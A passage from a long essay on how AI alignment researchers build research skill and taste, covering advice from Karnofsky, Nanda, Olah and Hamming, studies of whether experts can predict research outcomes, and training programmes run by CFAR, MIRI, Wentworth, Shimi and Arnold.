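*Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009), an earlier review, found that breaks helped most with tasks that call for many different ideas, and less with puzzles that need a single insight. Breaks also helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand. That fits the experience of Karnofsky, who says he often takes about eleven hours to draft a 15-page document and writes nothing for five of them. But laboratory tasks are short, so a benefit on them does not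 show that a researcher who has been stuck for six months should take a month off.

### The costs of urgency

Karnofsky describes work on wicked problems as "a bit of a mental health gauntlet". Someone sets a deadline without knowing how much work lies ahead, misses it and sees this as a personal failing. She then tries to catch up with a burst of extraordinary effort, and ends up exhausted and still far from finished. He prefers to aim for a little progress on 95% of days. He especially warns effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can, against planning to be heroes. He thinks they should expect to work normal hours, get distracted and take holidays like other productive people.

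People who think AI could kill everyone have an obvious reason to ignore this advice. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, thinks their urgency can also damage their thinking. He imagines a newcomer who is studying machine learning because it seems useful for alignment. When someone asks what has caught his attention lately, the newcomer shows them a video of an octopus making a strange swirling movement, and immediately suggests that it might be a mating dance or a way to scare off predators. He loves animal behaviour but has stopped thinking about it to make time for machine learning.

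Benson-Tilsen worries about losing this kind of play, which for him means following a thought because it is interesting, without having to justify it. Urgency can lead people to real thinking, such as asking what science they would need to reach a goal, but he believes it often leads them to rehearse arguments instead. It also displaces play, through which he thinks people find questions that nobody would have known to ask on purpose. Because people find different things fun, play leads them to explore different ideas. A field loses some of that variety if its members all study the same recommended textbooks as fast as possible.

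He is not against hard work or learning linear algebra quickly. He also sees that his advice is hard to follow deliberately, since someone who plays with mathematics because it will reduce the risk from AI is not really playing. He offers observations of himself and of newcomers he has met, but does not compare how they later did. The studies of incubation support him only slightly, because the people in them took breaks from a problem that someone had already set for them.

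Karnofsky gives nearly the opposite advice, which is to outline an argument as early as possible and not to spend long on undirected learning. The two are probably thinking of different stages of the work. An outline helps a person who already has a rough question and must produce an answer. Someone like Kwa, who could analyse a good pair of conflicting intuitions but couldn't come up with one, may benefit more from play.

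### When to stop

Karnofsky keeps projects from drifting by treating the first deadline as a "deadline to have a better deadline". If a researcher plans to answer nine subquestions in six months but has answered only one after three months, she is on course to take more than two years and should reduce the scope now. This rule requires work that she can divide into countable parts, which she may not be able to do at the start.

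Steinhardt is stricter about dropping an approach. Losing enthusiasm after a few failed attempts doesn't rule it out, because those attempts may be a tiny fraction of the ways to carry it out. When he feels pessimistic about an approach, he tries to show that it cannot work, and if he fails, he often becomes more optimistic. He once spent months on several approaches before seeing that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have worked out after a couple of weeks. By this standard, a researcher should drop an approach when she can explain why it fails and has checked whether a small change would avoid the problem.

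Some problems never yield such an explanation. Gillen then decides whether to continue by how excited he still is about the value of the research after arguing with people who disagree, or at least imagining their objections. Soares had similarly advised the team to pursue whatever source of hope feels most real. Excitement alone is a poor guide, because someone who has spent years on a problem has strong reasons to stay excited. Arguing with critics is more useful, and Kwa's experience with Shlegeris suggests doing it in the first month.

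A researcher may also want to know whether the problem is too hard for her. Kwa thinks people learning a skill should choose problems on which they succeed at least half the time. Gillen similarly planned to work on smaller problems that resemble the real one, partly to find out whether he should give up. Failure on such problems is much more informative than failure on hard ones. If a capable person would solve each of them half the time, she would fail six in a row less than 2% of the time, compared with 53% for the six hard angles above.

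Finally, when a researcher stops, the field loses less if she leaves a record. Gillen intended to write up the parts of his thinking that he considered valuable and safe to share. The ten people who each gave up after a year would have done better if each had started by reading why the person before them stopped.

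## What is research taste, and how is it acquired?

The ten people in that example would also have done better if one of them had seen at the start that the problem was worth three years of work. Research taste consists of such judgements, and each is a prediction. A researcher may predict that solving a problem will lead to other work, that an experiment will come out differently depending on which of two explanations is true, or that an explanation will still hold for a larger model. The first kind of prediction can take years to check, but the others often take only days or weeks.

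Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised more than 20 papers, uses the term in this broad sense in *My Research Process* (2025). He describes taste as a combination of quick intuition, enough knowledge of the subject to explain or overrule that intuition, a sense of what the field needs, and enough conviction to get through setbacks. He thinks that talent matters but that people mostly learn taste. He warns that newcomers usually acquire the conviction long before their intuitions are good.

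### Four stages of a project

In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda divides a project into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Ideation means choosing a problem, and a beginner can get one from a mentor.

During exploration, the researcher may have no hypothesis. She might start by asking what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. She varies the prompts, reads the outputs and draws a lot of plots. She judges her progress by how much she learns per hour.

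The understanding stage begins when she can state a hypothesis, such as that the model stores a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn. She then looks for evidence for and against it. In the distillation stage, she reduces her findings to a few claims, strengthens the evidence until a sceptical outsider would accept it, and writes up the results. Writing often reveals a missing experiment, so Nanda usually tells his students to start writing a month before a conference deadline.

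He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should be testing a hypothesis when they are still exploring. They expect the next step to be obvious and feel bad when it isn't. He recommends keeping a set of standard ways to get more information, which works well for researchers who have a model to experiment on, but theorists have fewer such methods.

Nanda also describes three attitudes that matter throughout a project: truth-seeking, prioritising and speed. On truth-seeking, he guesses that at least half of all papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough. He often dismisses a paper because he sees a simple, boring explanation that nobody tested. Prioritising means asking at regular, set times whether the current task is the best one, because someone who reconsiders constantly never finishes anything. Speed mostly means shortening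 the wait between an idea and its result, for example by testing the idea on a small model first. He also asks how he could find out as fast as possible that a direction is doomed, and recommends Steinhardt's essay on this.

Speed and truth-seeking can conflict, and Nanda handles this differently at each stage of research. During exploration, believing something false for a while does little harm if the researcher keeps trying to disprove it. When testing a hypothesis, the researcher needs measurements and should pick any examples at random, because it is easy to choose ones that favor the hypothesis without meaning to.

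### Why learners should start with short projects

Nanda compares acquiring taste to training a neural network, which performs poorly at first and improves with examples. Researchers get few examples, because it can take months to learn whether a project was a good idea. *A Model of Research Skill*, which draws on interviews with Nanda and others, also suggests that research gives worse feedback than programming or running a start-up.

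A mentor can provide more examples. If a student asks whether to run experiment A or B, she gets an answer in a minute without running either. Nanda advises her to write down beforehand what she expects the mentor to say, then ask about every difference, and also to repeat the mentor's reasoning in her own words until the mentor agrees she has understood it.

His plan for people learning interpretability, which he updated in September 2025, sorts skills by how soon the learner finds out whether she did well:

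| Time until feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing and debugging experiments, interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck, writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment, recognising a bad idea in advance, deciding when to give up |
| Months | Coming up with good ideas |

The learner spends at most a month on the basics, such as programming a small language model from scratch. Nanda warns against spending months reading papers first. For the next two to four weeks she does throwaway projects of one to five days each, such as reproducing a published result and then trying it on a newer model. She takes ideas from papers or mentors because she can't yet judge ideas well. After each project she spends at least an hour working out what went wrong. Then she moves on to sprints of one or two weeks.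 After each sprint she drops the project unless it is going very well, in which case she continues it as a longer project.

A learner who does six three-day projects in a month starts, gets stuck and stops six times. With one month-long project, she would do so only once or twice and would find it harder to abandon a bad idea. But short projects teach her little about which problems matter, because nobody can tell after three days whether a result will still be useful in three years. Short projects suit interpretability unusually well, since many of its experiments take minutes. Conceptual researchers get far fewer results of their own to learn from, so they would have to rely more on a mentor's opinions.

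### Exercises for testing taste

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests ways to get many quick verdicts on research ideas instead of a few slow ones. He uses "taste" more narrowly to mean choosing good problems. In his first exercise, a researcher lists her ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones they still disagree about after she has reflected. Nanda adds that she should rate them herself before seeing the mentor's scores.

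In the second exercise, she watches for other people trying ideas she has had and compares the results with what she expected. Seeing someone else publish her idea can be uncomfortable, but she learns whether it worked without having to test it herself. Olah also recommends interviewing researchers about how they choose problems and reading about scientists who pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored.

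Watching other people's attempts is a better test than asking a mentor, because it shows what happened, not just what the mentor thinks would happen. Nanda suggests a similar exercise with papers, in which the reader stops after the introduction, predicts the methods and main results, and then reads on. But researchers publish successes more often than failures, so someone who practises only on papers may come to expect success too often. She can avoid this by predicting the results of her own experiments before she runs them.

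To learn much from these predictions, she has to score them. One common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability she gave and what happened, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. Suppose she gives each of ten experiments an 80% chance of working, and six of them work:

(6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.28

Six successes out of ten may feel like good judgement, but she would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

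She also needs to make many predictions. Someone who is right 60% of the time on two-way questions needs about 200 predictions for a good chance of showing that she beats a coin toss. If she predicts the result of one experiment every working day, she will get there in under a year. If she predicts only whether projects will succeed, and finishes three a year, it will take more than 60 years. So she can use her own record to test her taste in experiments, but she won't finish enough projects in a career to learn much about her taste in problems that way.

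### Hamming's questions

*You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986) describes a blunter way to examine one's choice of problem. Hamming spent 30 years as a mathematician at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company. He started eating lunch with the chemists there and asked them what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why, if their work was not important and was unlikely to lead to anything important, they were at Bell Labs doing it, and after that he had to eat lunch elsewhere.

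Hamming's questions make researchers compare two things they usually consider separately, the problems they think are important and the one they are working on. A researcher whose project is not on her list of important problems has to explain why or consider changing projects. Hamming did not count a problem as important unless someone had a reasonable way to approach it, so he excluded time travel and antigravity. He thought great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when they see a way to approach one. This is more practical advice for someone who is stuck than telling her to start with the hardest problem immediately.

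One of the chemists, Dave McCall, told Hamming that autumn that he had thought about the question all summer. McCall later became head of his department, which Hamming took as a sign that the question had helped him. But McCall had said he had not changed his research, so his success is weak evidence that the question leads people to better problems.

Hamming's better argument that great work isn't just luck is that people such as Albert Einstein and Claude Shannon did it several times. But one success can help cause the next. Hamming thought so little of a colleague named Clogston that he would have fired him. Then Clogston invented a new kind of cable, gained confidence and had a steady stream of good ideas.

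### Can experts predict which ideas will work?

Two studies tested whether experts can judge research ideas from a written description. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed researchers pairs of ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. They asked which idea would do better on a set of benchmarks, and took the correct answers from published papers.

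The 25 participants worked in natural language processing, and 68% of them had published on the topic they were judging. Five people judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per judgement. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than a coin toss. The figure rose to 60% when Wen and colleagues kept only the most accurate expert on each topic, but they could identify those experts only by looking at the answers. If five people each guessed by tossing a coin for nine pairs, the luckiest would be right about 69% of the time on average, so the 60% is not evidence of special skill.

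Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. The trained model was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Without this training, it and other leading models of the time did no better than chance. The trained system was also right on 63.6% of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. Wen and colleagues could not rule out that it relied on superficial cues. If it didn't, its success supports Nanda's view that taste comes from seeing many examples, though 6,000 is far more than a person could get from her own projects.

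The study is weaker evidence against the experts' taste than it seems. With only 45 pairs of ideas, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The ideas had appeared in papers, so researchers had presumably discarded many bad ones, and good taste may help mainly with rejecting those. The experts also predicted only which method would win on benchmarks, and did not judge whether the problem was worth solving.

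Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had researchers carry ideas out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their idea and wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Si and colleagues compared these scores with those that experts had given the same ideas from their descriptions alone, on a scale from 1 to 10:

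| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone had tried the ideas, the AI ones scored significantly higher than the human ones. Afterwards the human ideas scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been chance.

The experts predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost perfectly, but they showed little sign of knowing which ideas would succeed. Across individual ideas, the correlation between predicted and later effectiveness scores was just 0.02. For overall scores it was 0.16, though with only 19 ideas the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6.

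The reviewers' comments help explain this. Reviewers who saw only a description often assumed the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that it was hard to predict whether they would. Reviewers of the finished papers could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

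In both studies, people judged written descriptions and couldn't try anything out. A researcher who can test an idea in an afternoon doesn't need to guess so accurately, which supports Nanda's emphasis on quick experiments. The results cast doubt on Olah's first exercise, in which a mentor rates a list of 20 ideas, because these experts did poorly at much the same task.

### Does a mentor pass on taste or fashion?

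A student who learns to predict her mentor's opinions will also learn the mentor's mistakes. If the whole field shares those mistakes, learning from more mentors will not correct them, and fellowships such as MATS could spread them faster.

Nanda's own career shows how copying a mentor's taste can mislead a student. In his plan for learners, he lists several fads that were popular in interpretability for a year or so before people found their limits. He had worked on two of them himself: studying tiny models trained on simple mathematical tasks, and making small improvements to sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a model's internal activity into simpler parts. A student who had copied his taste perfectly a few years earlier would have learned to value work that he now advises newcomers to avoid, and would have had to change her mind when she saw the results, as he did.

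Wen and colleagues' study is only weak evidence that experts share a mistaken taste. Each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, even though the majority did no better than chance. But in groups of five people tossing coins, each person would agree with the group's majority about 69% of the time, which is only a little less often than the experts did.

Taste is also hard to separate from fashion in studies that use the research community's preferences as the standard. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned from citations to judge which papers would have more impact, including papers from later years. It shows that the community's approval is predictable, but fashions can be predictable too. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports that AI systems fall well short of human research communities in taste, mainly when choosing concrete approaches. By that standard,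 a system would score worse for rightly ignoring a fashion.

Some researchers conclude that students should ignore their mentors. Olah quotes Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, who said most of his mistakes came from listening to mentors he respected, and most of his best work began with ideas everyone called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving advice. He also suspects many doctoral students would struggle to set their own direction from the start.

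A mentor's bad advice is less dangerous about experiments than about problems, because an experiment's result will often expose it within days. Bad advice about which problem matters can go uncorrected for years, so a student choosing a problem should ask for the mentor's reasons and not just a rating. Olah suggests finding a neighbouring group of researchers with different taste and stating the strongest version of their view. A student can also ask her mentor to predict the results of her experiments, then score those predictions alongside her own. After a year she would have some idea of when to trust the mentor's judgement over hers.

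## What happened when programmes tried to teach the thinking itself?

Mentors pass on their ways of thinking to a few students at a time. Since 2015, several groups have tried to teach the thinking more directly, through exercises a whole class can do.

### Three weeks with CFAR and MIRI

By the end of 2014, CFAR had workshops that participants liked and apparently benefited from, but it wanted a larger effect on the world. CFAR wrote in its review of 2015 that it had wanted to show it could sometimes improve people's thinking enough for them to start work in a field short of talent. Alignment was such a field, and in July 2015 CFAR ran a free three-week summer fellows programme for MIRI. The idea came late, and CFAR went ahead only once it expected at least 14 good participants. It looked for mathematical ability but set no formal entry requirements.

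MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) gives the timetable of the second round, which lasted 16 days and had 14 attendees, from undergraduates to assistant professors. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat. After a day off, they spent two days studying MIRI's research agenda and three days working together on research problems. After another day off, they spent three days practising forecasting, discussing security mindset, talking with MIRI's researchers and planning. At most seven of the 16 days went on general thinking skills, and much of the rest introduced capable people to MIRI's problems and staff.

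MIRI said the programme was mainly meant to develop problem-solving skills and mathematical intuition, and to give a crash course in its research. It had also found the programme useful for identifying people to hire. One full-time and two part-time researchers had come from the 2015 round.

Nate Soares called that round a "resounding success", but one participant objected that it wasn't clear anyone had gained a new skill. The participant said people had learned new ideas, used skills they already had, changed their minds about some things and made friends, and that this was more than enough to explain the hires. Soares answered that he had never claimed to have improved the median participant. He thought the programme had changed a few people drastically, and that at least one of the hires would not have happened without it. He had expected it only to nudge a few people slightly towards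 alignment, so turning even one very talented person into a researcher within three weeks was far better than he had hoped. Another reader found this a peculiar definition of success, since CFAR could hardly use it to advertise a workshop.

Soares and the participant could both be right. One excellent researcher might be worth the cost to MIRI, however she came to work there. But that doesn't show that the lessons improved her thinking, because three weeks of working together also let MIRI assess participants thoroughly as potential hires. Earlier in 2015, CFAR had tried to measure improvement more directly by devising a score for how useful participants were before and after training, but it found the score unwieldy and awkward to apply to people it knew, and stopped using it regularly.

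Some of CFAR's staff later became more modest about what training can do. Andrew Critch, one of its early instructors, told Raymond Arnold he was surprised by how rarely participants applied numbers to their own lives. An annoyance that takes ten minutes a day takes 60 hours a year, so getting rid of it is worth a week's work, but few people do the calculation. Critch listed 19 abilities that a generally competent person needs. He was not optimistic about teaching all 19 to someone who had none, but he hoped to find people who had 17 and teach them the last two. In *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a participant remembers an instructor saying much the same, and felt that the workshop had taught them at least two. On this view, CFAR depends heavily on selecting the right participants. Critch thought the usual $4,000 fee did much of this selection, because people who considered it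 a fair price probably had most of the abilities already.

Anna Salamon came to doubt the techniques themselves. When she taught secondary-school students a method for reaching goals, nearly all of them tried it on goals such as starting their homework earlier. She was fairly sure they would rather have kept finishing it at the last minute and doing recreational mathematics in the meantime. She worries that people who learn such methods without really wanting anything become better at pursuing whatever those around them approve of, such as seeming to care about AI risk. *Comment reply* describes her later experimental workshops, in which participants were supposed to focus on investigating or building something rather than on fitting their minds to a premade set of "rationality habits".

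### Wentworth's teams and workshops

John Wentworth used the summer 2022 round of MATS to test his ideas about producing strong researchers. In *MATS Models* (2022), he explains why he put his participants into teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helps the theorist explain her ideas and writes up the team's work.

Wentworth takes the first two roles from the history of the transistor. Its inventors noticed odd behaviour in semiconductors, came up with a theory to explain it and built a device based on that theory. When the device did not behave as predicted, they had a new oddity to explain. Wentworth argues that there are far too many possible theories for anyone to find the right one by thought alone, and too many possible experiments to run without a theory to narrow the choice. Few people are good at both theory and experiment, so he pairs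 people who are good at one with people who are good at the other.

The third role comes from a claim Wentworth attributes to Soares, that turning a vague intuition into mathematics is work for at most two people, and that the second should only help. The helper asks for examples and repeats what she has understood. She doesn't contribute her own ideas, because she could easily replace the half-formed intuition with a different one. Wentworth limits the team to three because he thinks a fourth person usually ends up watching. He based this on reasoning and experience, and did not compare these teams with other kinds.

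Training took up only three weeks that summer. Wentworth ran a longer course in late 2022, with four online sessions a week for six weeks, each lasting one or sometimes two hours. A participant called Rohan described it day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*.

One exercise, the game tree, is a group version of the builder-breaker method. Participants cover as many alignment proposals as they can in one document, branching from each into its failures and possible repairs. Suppose one proposal is to train a model on people's ratings of its answers. It fails if the raters approve of something harmful that they don't understand. Someone suggests giving the raters an AI assistant, which fails if they can't check what the assistant tells them. A second proposal, debate between AI systems, fails if the human judge can't tell which side is right.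 Both branches run into the same problem, that people cannot reliably judge work they cannot follow.

Wentworth wants newcomers to find such recurring obstacles early, instead of spending years on subproblems that avoid them. As evidence that the method works, he says that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI all arrived by very different paths at ontology identification, the problem of matching a model's concepts to human ones. Christiano got there within months of adopting builder-breaker. But all three worked in a small field and could read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. When about 15 people played the game together during the summer, they built one enormous tree, and many complained that they couldn't keep track of it.

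In the hypercomputer exercise, participants imagine a device on a USB stick that can finish any program within microseconds, however many steps it takes. They write a program for a task they choose, such as working out what a user means by an instruction in English and then doing it. They may leave a function empty with a note describing what it should do. For this task, a participant might write a program that simulates every possible plan and picks the one the user would most approve of. The hypercomputer can search through all the plans, but she still has to write the function that recognises what the user would approve of, and she finds that she doesn't know how. The exercise separates problems that need more computing power from problems that nobody knows how to state.

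Rohan got little from it. He couldn't think of any concrete way to begin, so he never reached the obstacles he was supposed to notice.

Vivek Hebbar, one of Thomas Kwa's teammates at MIRI, set a similar problem in October 2022. People who applied to work with him and Soares through MATS could describe a program that would solve the diamond puzzle with unlimited computing power. He asked for detailed pseudocode because a description in words often hides the hardest part. Applicants who expected their program to work had to suppose that it had failed and explain how. Alternatively, they could take an existing proposal and a specific task, such as guarding a vault, work out exactly what two or three of Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments for catastrophe would mean in that case, and look for loopholes in the arguments. MIRI planned to award prizes of about $5,000 for excellent answers.

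One admirer said the problems led people to work on central questions and put their confusion into words. But the problems were also an entrance exam, so if people who did well on them later succeeded, that would not show that the problems had taught them anything.

For the ball and cup exercise, Wentworth set up a curved toy-car track on a table. He would release a metal ball at the top, and groups had to say where on the floor to put a cup so that the ball would land in it. They could ask for any measurement they liked, and tried to succeed on the first attempt. It is easy to get this wrong with perfect arithmetic. Suppose that the ball descends 30 cm on the track, leaves it horizontally and falls another 80 cm to the floor. If all the energy from the descent goes into forward motion, the ball should land this far from the table:

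2 × √(0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 0.98 metres

But a rolling ball also uses energy to spin. If it is solid and does not slip, it leaves the track about 15% more slowly and lands at about 0.83 metres, so the first answer misses by 15 cm. A group that asks for the ball's speed at the end of the track avoids this error even if nobody has thought about spin. Rohan enjoyed the exercise and thought he had learned a couple of interesting things.

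In the conjecture workshop, people work in pairs, with one as the helper, to turn an intuition into a mathematical claim. In Wentworth's example, someone starts with a story about a party. She wants ten people, who could all be doing different things that night, to be in the same room. She then claims that her invitations have to agree with each other, because the party will fail if half of them give a different time. Next she generalises this to the claim that any system that steers part of the world into one of a few possible states must take actions that "point in the same direction". After that she says what kind of mathematical object each part of the claim is. For example, each action might have to select outcomes that score highly on some measure of how likely the party is to succeed. Finally, she changes whatever the mathematics leaves free and checks that the party could vary in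 the same way. If the formula doesn't mention the venue, it shouldn't matter which room she picks.

The helper keeps asking for physical examples. Wentworth found that almost everyone is too polite in this role and should interrupt more often and complain when an example is vague.

Participants struggled more with the conjecture itself. Rohan couldn't quickly find a suitable one and used a statement that didn't really make sense. Wentworth later said that, apart from allowing too little time, this was the only workshop he had run badly. A conjecture needs some assumed properties and others that follow from them. Many participants stopped after producing a definition, so "they didn't have an actual claim". In the party example, one would have to define what it means for actions to point in the same direction, then claim that nobody can reliably bring ten people together without such actions.

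Rohan could not do several of the other exercises either. On the first day he was supposed to disagree with a series of partners about alignment, and noticed he had few views of his own. He found it hard to play the game tree because he didn't know the existing proposals well enough. In the week on experiments, participants trained a small image classifier and measured how its behaviour changed when they nudged its internal settings in different directions. He and some others didn't get very far, and Wentworth later recommended his linear algebra lectures to people who had trouble with it. These failures seem to come more from missing knowledge than from bad habits of thought. They suggest that some thinking exercises only help people who already know the subject, which would make it harder to teach the thinking separately.

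The course had some benefits. Rohan found exercises he wanted to repeat, such as writing down everything he knew about alignment, and learned that he preferred theory and writing to experiments. Wentworth said after the summer round that participants highly valued the workshops, but he had no idea whether the skills would last or how often people would have to practise. He thought it would take about a year to produce researchers with skills like his own, because they would have to learn much more technical material and work on famously hard problems. He had spent at least a month on each of several such problems, including beating the financial markets and the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved puzzle about sequences of whole numbers. He insists that students must try to solve the problem outright, not just make progress on it.

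### Why Refine ended after one cohort

Adam Shimi thought this kind of mentoring was part of the problem. In 2022, while working at Conjecture, he believed alignment needed many more conceptual researchers with different approaches. Programmes such as MATS produced new researchers by attaching them to established ones, who passed on their assumptions along with their advice. People who tried to start alone got almost no feedback. He also thought false requirements, such as reading all the earlier literature or mastering advanced mathematics, put off many newcomers.

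His answer was Refine, a three-month incubator modelled on start-up incubators. Participants would read and debate the history and philosophy of science for two weeks, then spend ten weeks proposing ideas, discussing them with Shimi and writing them up. In each discussion they would look for the idea's assumptions, its limits and anything worth keeping even if the idea was wrong. Shimi was a general mentor with no agenda of his own to pass on. From August to October 2022, Refine paid five people a stipend and covered their travel and housing. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

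Shimi's stated aim from the start was to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas". In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, he reports that none of the five participants met it. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found an opportunity to help build the field, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment.

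The participants all said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They had published about 25 posts between them, and several established researchers said the participants understood alignment deeply by the end, though others were more critical. Without the target, Shimi could easily have reported Refine as a success.

He blamed the failure partly on selection. He had advertised in effective altruist and rationalist circles and attracted people who were similar in many ways, so he was unlikely to find a linguist or a sociologist. All five were also weak in at least one trait that independent researchers need, such as generating their own ideas or coping with the emotional and material strain. He also thought the teaching had been too loose. If he had begun with a survey of the field and explicit exercises in finding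 holes in models of alignment, he could have spent the later weeks improving ideas instead of translating them into terms relevant to the problem.

This is a harsh verdict on a small trial. If each participant had had a one in five chance of creating a new agenda, there would still have been about a one in three chance that all five failed. Shimi was also judging them a few weeks after the programme ended, and a new agenda can take years to develop. But he had other reasons for not running a second cohort. MATS was growing and seemed willing to adopt some of his ideas. More importantly, he had begun to doubt the programme's aim. Training new people to look for new directions left them to find out what would solve alignment. He had a plan for working on that question himself, and thought he was worse at running programmes than most people who ran them.

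### Arnold's puzzles

Raymond Arnold, who designed the tally-mark exercise for noticing confusion, agreed with Shimi that feedback was scarce and tried to create more. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), he argues that people can learn to think better, even about confusing questions, if they practise at the edge of their ability and quickly find out how they did. He thought CFAR had started from the vague goal of clear thinking and taken a step or two towards something concrete. He wanted instead to start with problems that have definite answers and move gradually towards vaguer ones.

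He began with *Thinking Physics*, a collection of puzzles that require little mathematics. He took as long as he needed to be 95% sure of an answer, looked it up, and asked himself how he could have solved the puzzle better. He graded himself mainly on whether he had learned something about how to think. He also checked whether he was improving at the puzzles and, eventually, at his job designing forum software.

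In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* (2024), he says he worked on these puzzles for about five hours a day for two weeks and was useless in the evenings. At first he looked up the answer when he felt fairly sure and had run out of ideas, and he was wrong more often than right. Then, on one puzzle, his understanding became so clear that any other answer would have surprised him. He still made mistakes afterwards, mostly through impatience, but he could tell when part of his understanding was vague. Deconfusion requires a similar skill, that of knowing whether one is still confused.

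Arnold's best-known exercise uses the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which the rules of each level are sentences made of blocks that the player can push around. If the player breaks up "wall is stop", for example, she can walk through walls. People normally learn the game by moving things and seeing what happens, but Arnold asked players to plan a complete solution before touching anything and to write down how likely each step was to work. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024) describes individual sessions with three junior alignment researchers. Each decided that a level was impossible unless some dubious assumption was true, and gave that assumption a probability of about 70%. It was false. Each then tried a second assumption and a third, still at around 70%, though one of them came down to 60%. All nine predictions were wrong. If the probabilities had been accurate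 and the attempts independent, the chance of this would have been less than one in 30,000.

Part of their reasoning was sound. A designer made the level, so it had to have a solution, and some surprising assumption probably was true. But they had no good reason to think it was the first one that came to mind. A researcher whose plan for aligning AI will work only if models turn out to have some convenient property is in a worse position, because nobody has guaranteed that her problem has a solution.

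A later group included more experienced people, several of them pessimists, and Arnold thought it did better overall. One solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had predicted failure. A third gave himself about even odds three times. He had expected surprises, but the ones he met unsettled him so much that he began to doubt long-term planning altogether. The group was too small to show whether experience or pessimism helped.

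Dmitry Vaintrob disagreed with people who seemed to conclude from such results that alignment researchers should get better at solving complicated puzzles at the first attempt. He thought the more obvious conclusion was that researchers should avoid having to do so if at all possible. He did not think Arnold was the main person making this mistake. Arnold drew the narrower lesson that researchers should list the assumptions their plans depend on and ask what they would do if those were false.

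A reader called aysja made a more basic objection to Arnold's method. To use feedback, a person needs a goal, a way to measure the distance to it, and a way to get closer. An engineer has all three, but someone in a young science often doesn't know what she is aiming at. Darwin set out on the *Beagle* assuming that species were permanent. Checking his predictions about rock formations may have sharpened his eye, but aysja could not see what feedback would have led him to the idea that species change. She also thought Arnold's method could do harm. A researcher used to quick, clear results may replace her confusion with the nearest formally defined concept, or give up on the subject. In aysja's view, curiosity and obsession keep people going through years of confusion, and puzzles with ready-made questions train neither.

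Arnold replied that he was talking about how to train people, not how they should do research. He agreed that *Thinking Physics* was inadequate, and said he would consider the project a failure if he had not found much better exercises within six months. But he thought the harm aysja feared was already happening, because people were drifting into machine learning experiments that gave them clear results. Their main alternative was to choose a direction, explore it for years and hope they had good taste. He wanted to give people a better option. He also expected aysja could invent some worthwhile exercises herself if she spent a day trying.

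Another reader doubted that they would help. Everyone he had seen practising with quick feedback was working on trivial problems, and he guessed that the skill would carry over mainly to other trivial problems. He admitted that Michael Faraday was evidence against him, since Faraday got excellent feedback from his experiments and also asked excellent new questions. But that feedback came from the phenomenon Faraday was trying to understand, not from practice puzzles. His example shows that quick feedback and original questions can go together, but it is little evidence on whether a game can train people to ask such questions.

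Arnold's later results don't settle the dispute. He did not return to the project properly for some months, and then spent six weeks designing a training programme. He explained in *Rationality Research Report* (2024) that he wanted to increase the number and quality of hours people spend thinking about existential risks. In July 2024, almost a year after his first proposal, he wrote that he had no outcome where he could say "okay this clearly helps". He had also taken only a couple of hours to become good at a game for judging one's own certainty, but found that the skill carried over poorly to questions he cared about.

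That September he listed the skills that had proved most useful, both during practice and at work. Some were ordinary, such as taking naps and using large sheets of paper for problems too big to hold in his head. He also recommended working backwards from the goal and keeping at least three hypotheses in mind, because people with two tend to treat all evidence as favouring one or the other. He still considered himself bad at patience. Later he concentrated on helping people use the skills in their jobs, with five-minute versions and a list of questions to answer every morning. This brings the practice closer to real work but makes its effects harder to check, since people rarely find out at work whether they thought well that day.

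### A month without output

The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar for thirty people held in a Bohemian chateau in April and May 2026, took a position much closer to aysja's. They believed that alignment still lacked the concepts it needed to state its main problems. They thought the usual programmes made this worse, because a newcomer who has to show results within a few months must work within somebody else's framing of the problem. The organisers wanted to give people time to look for better framings.

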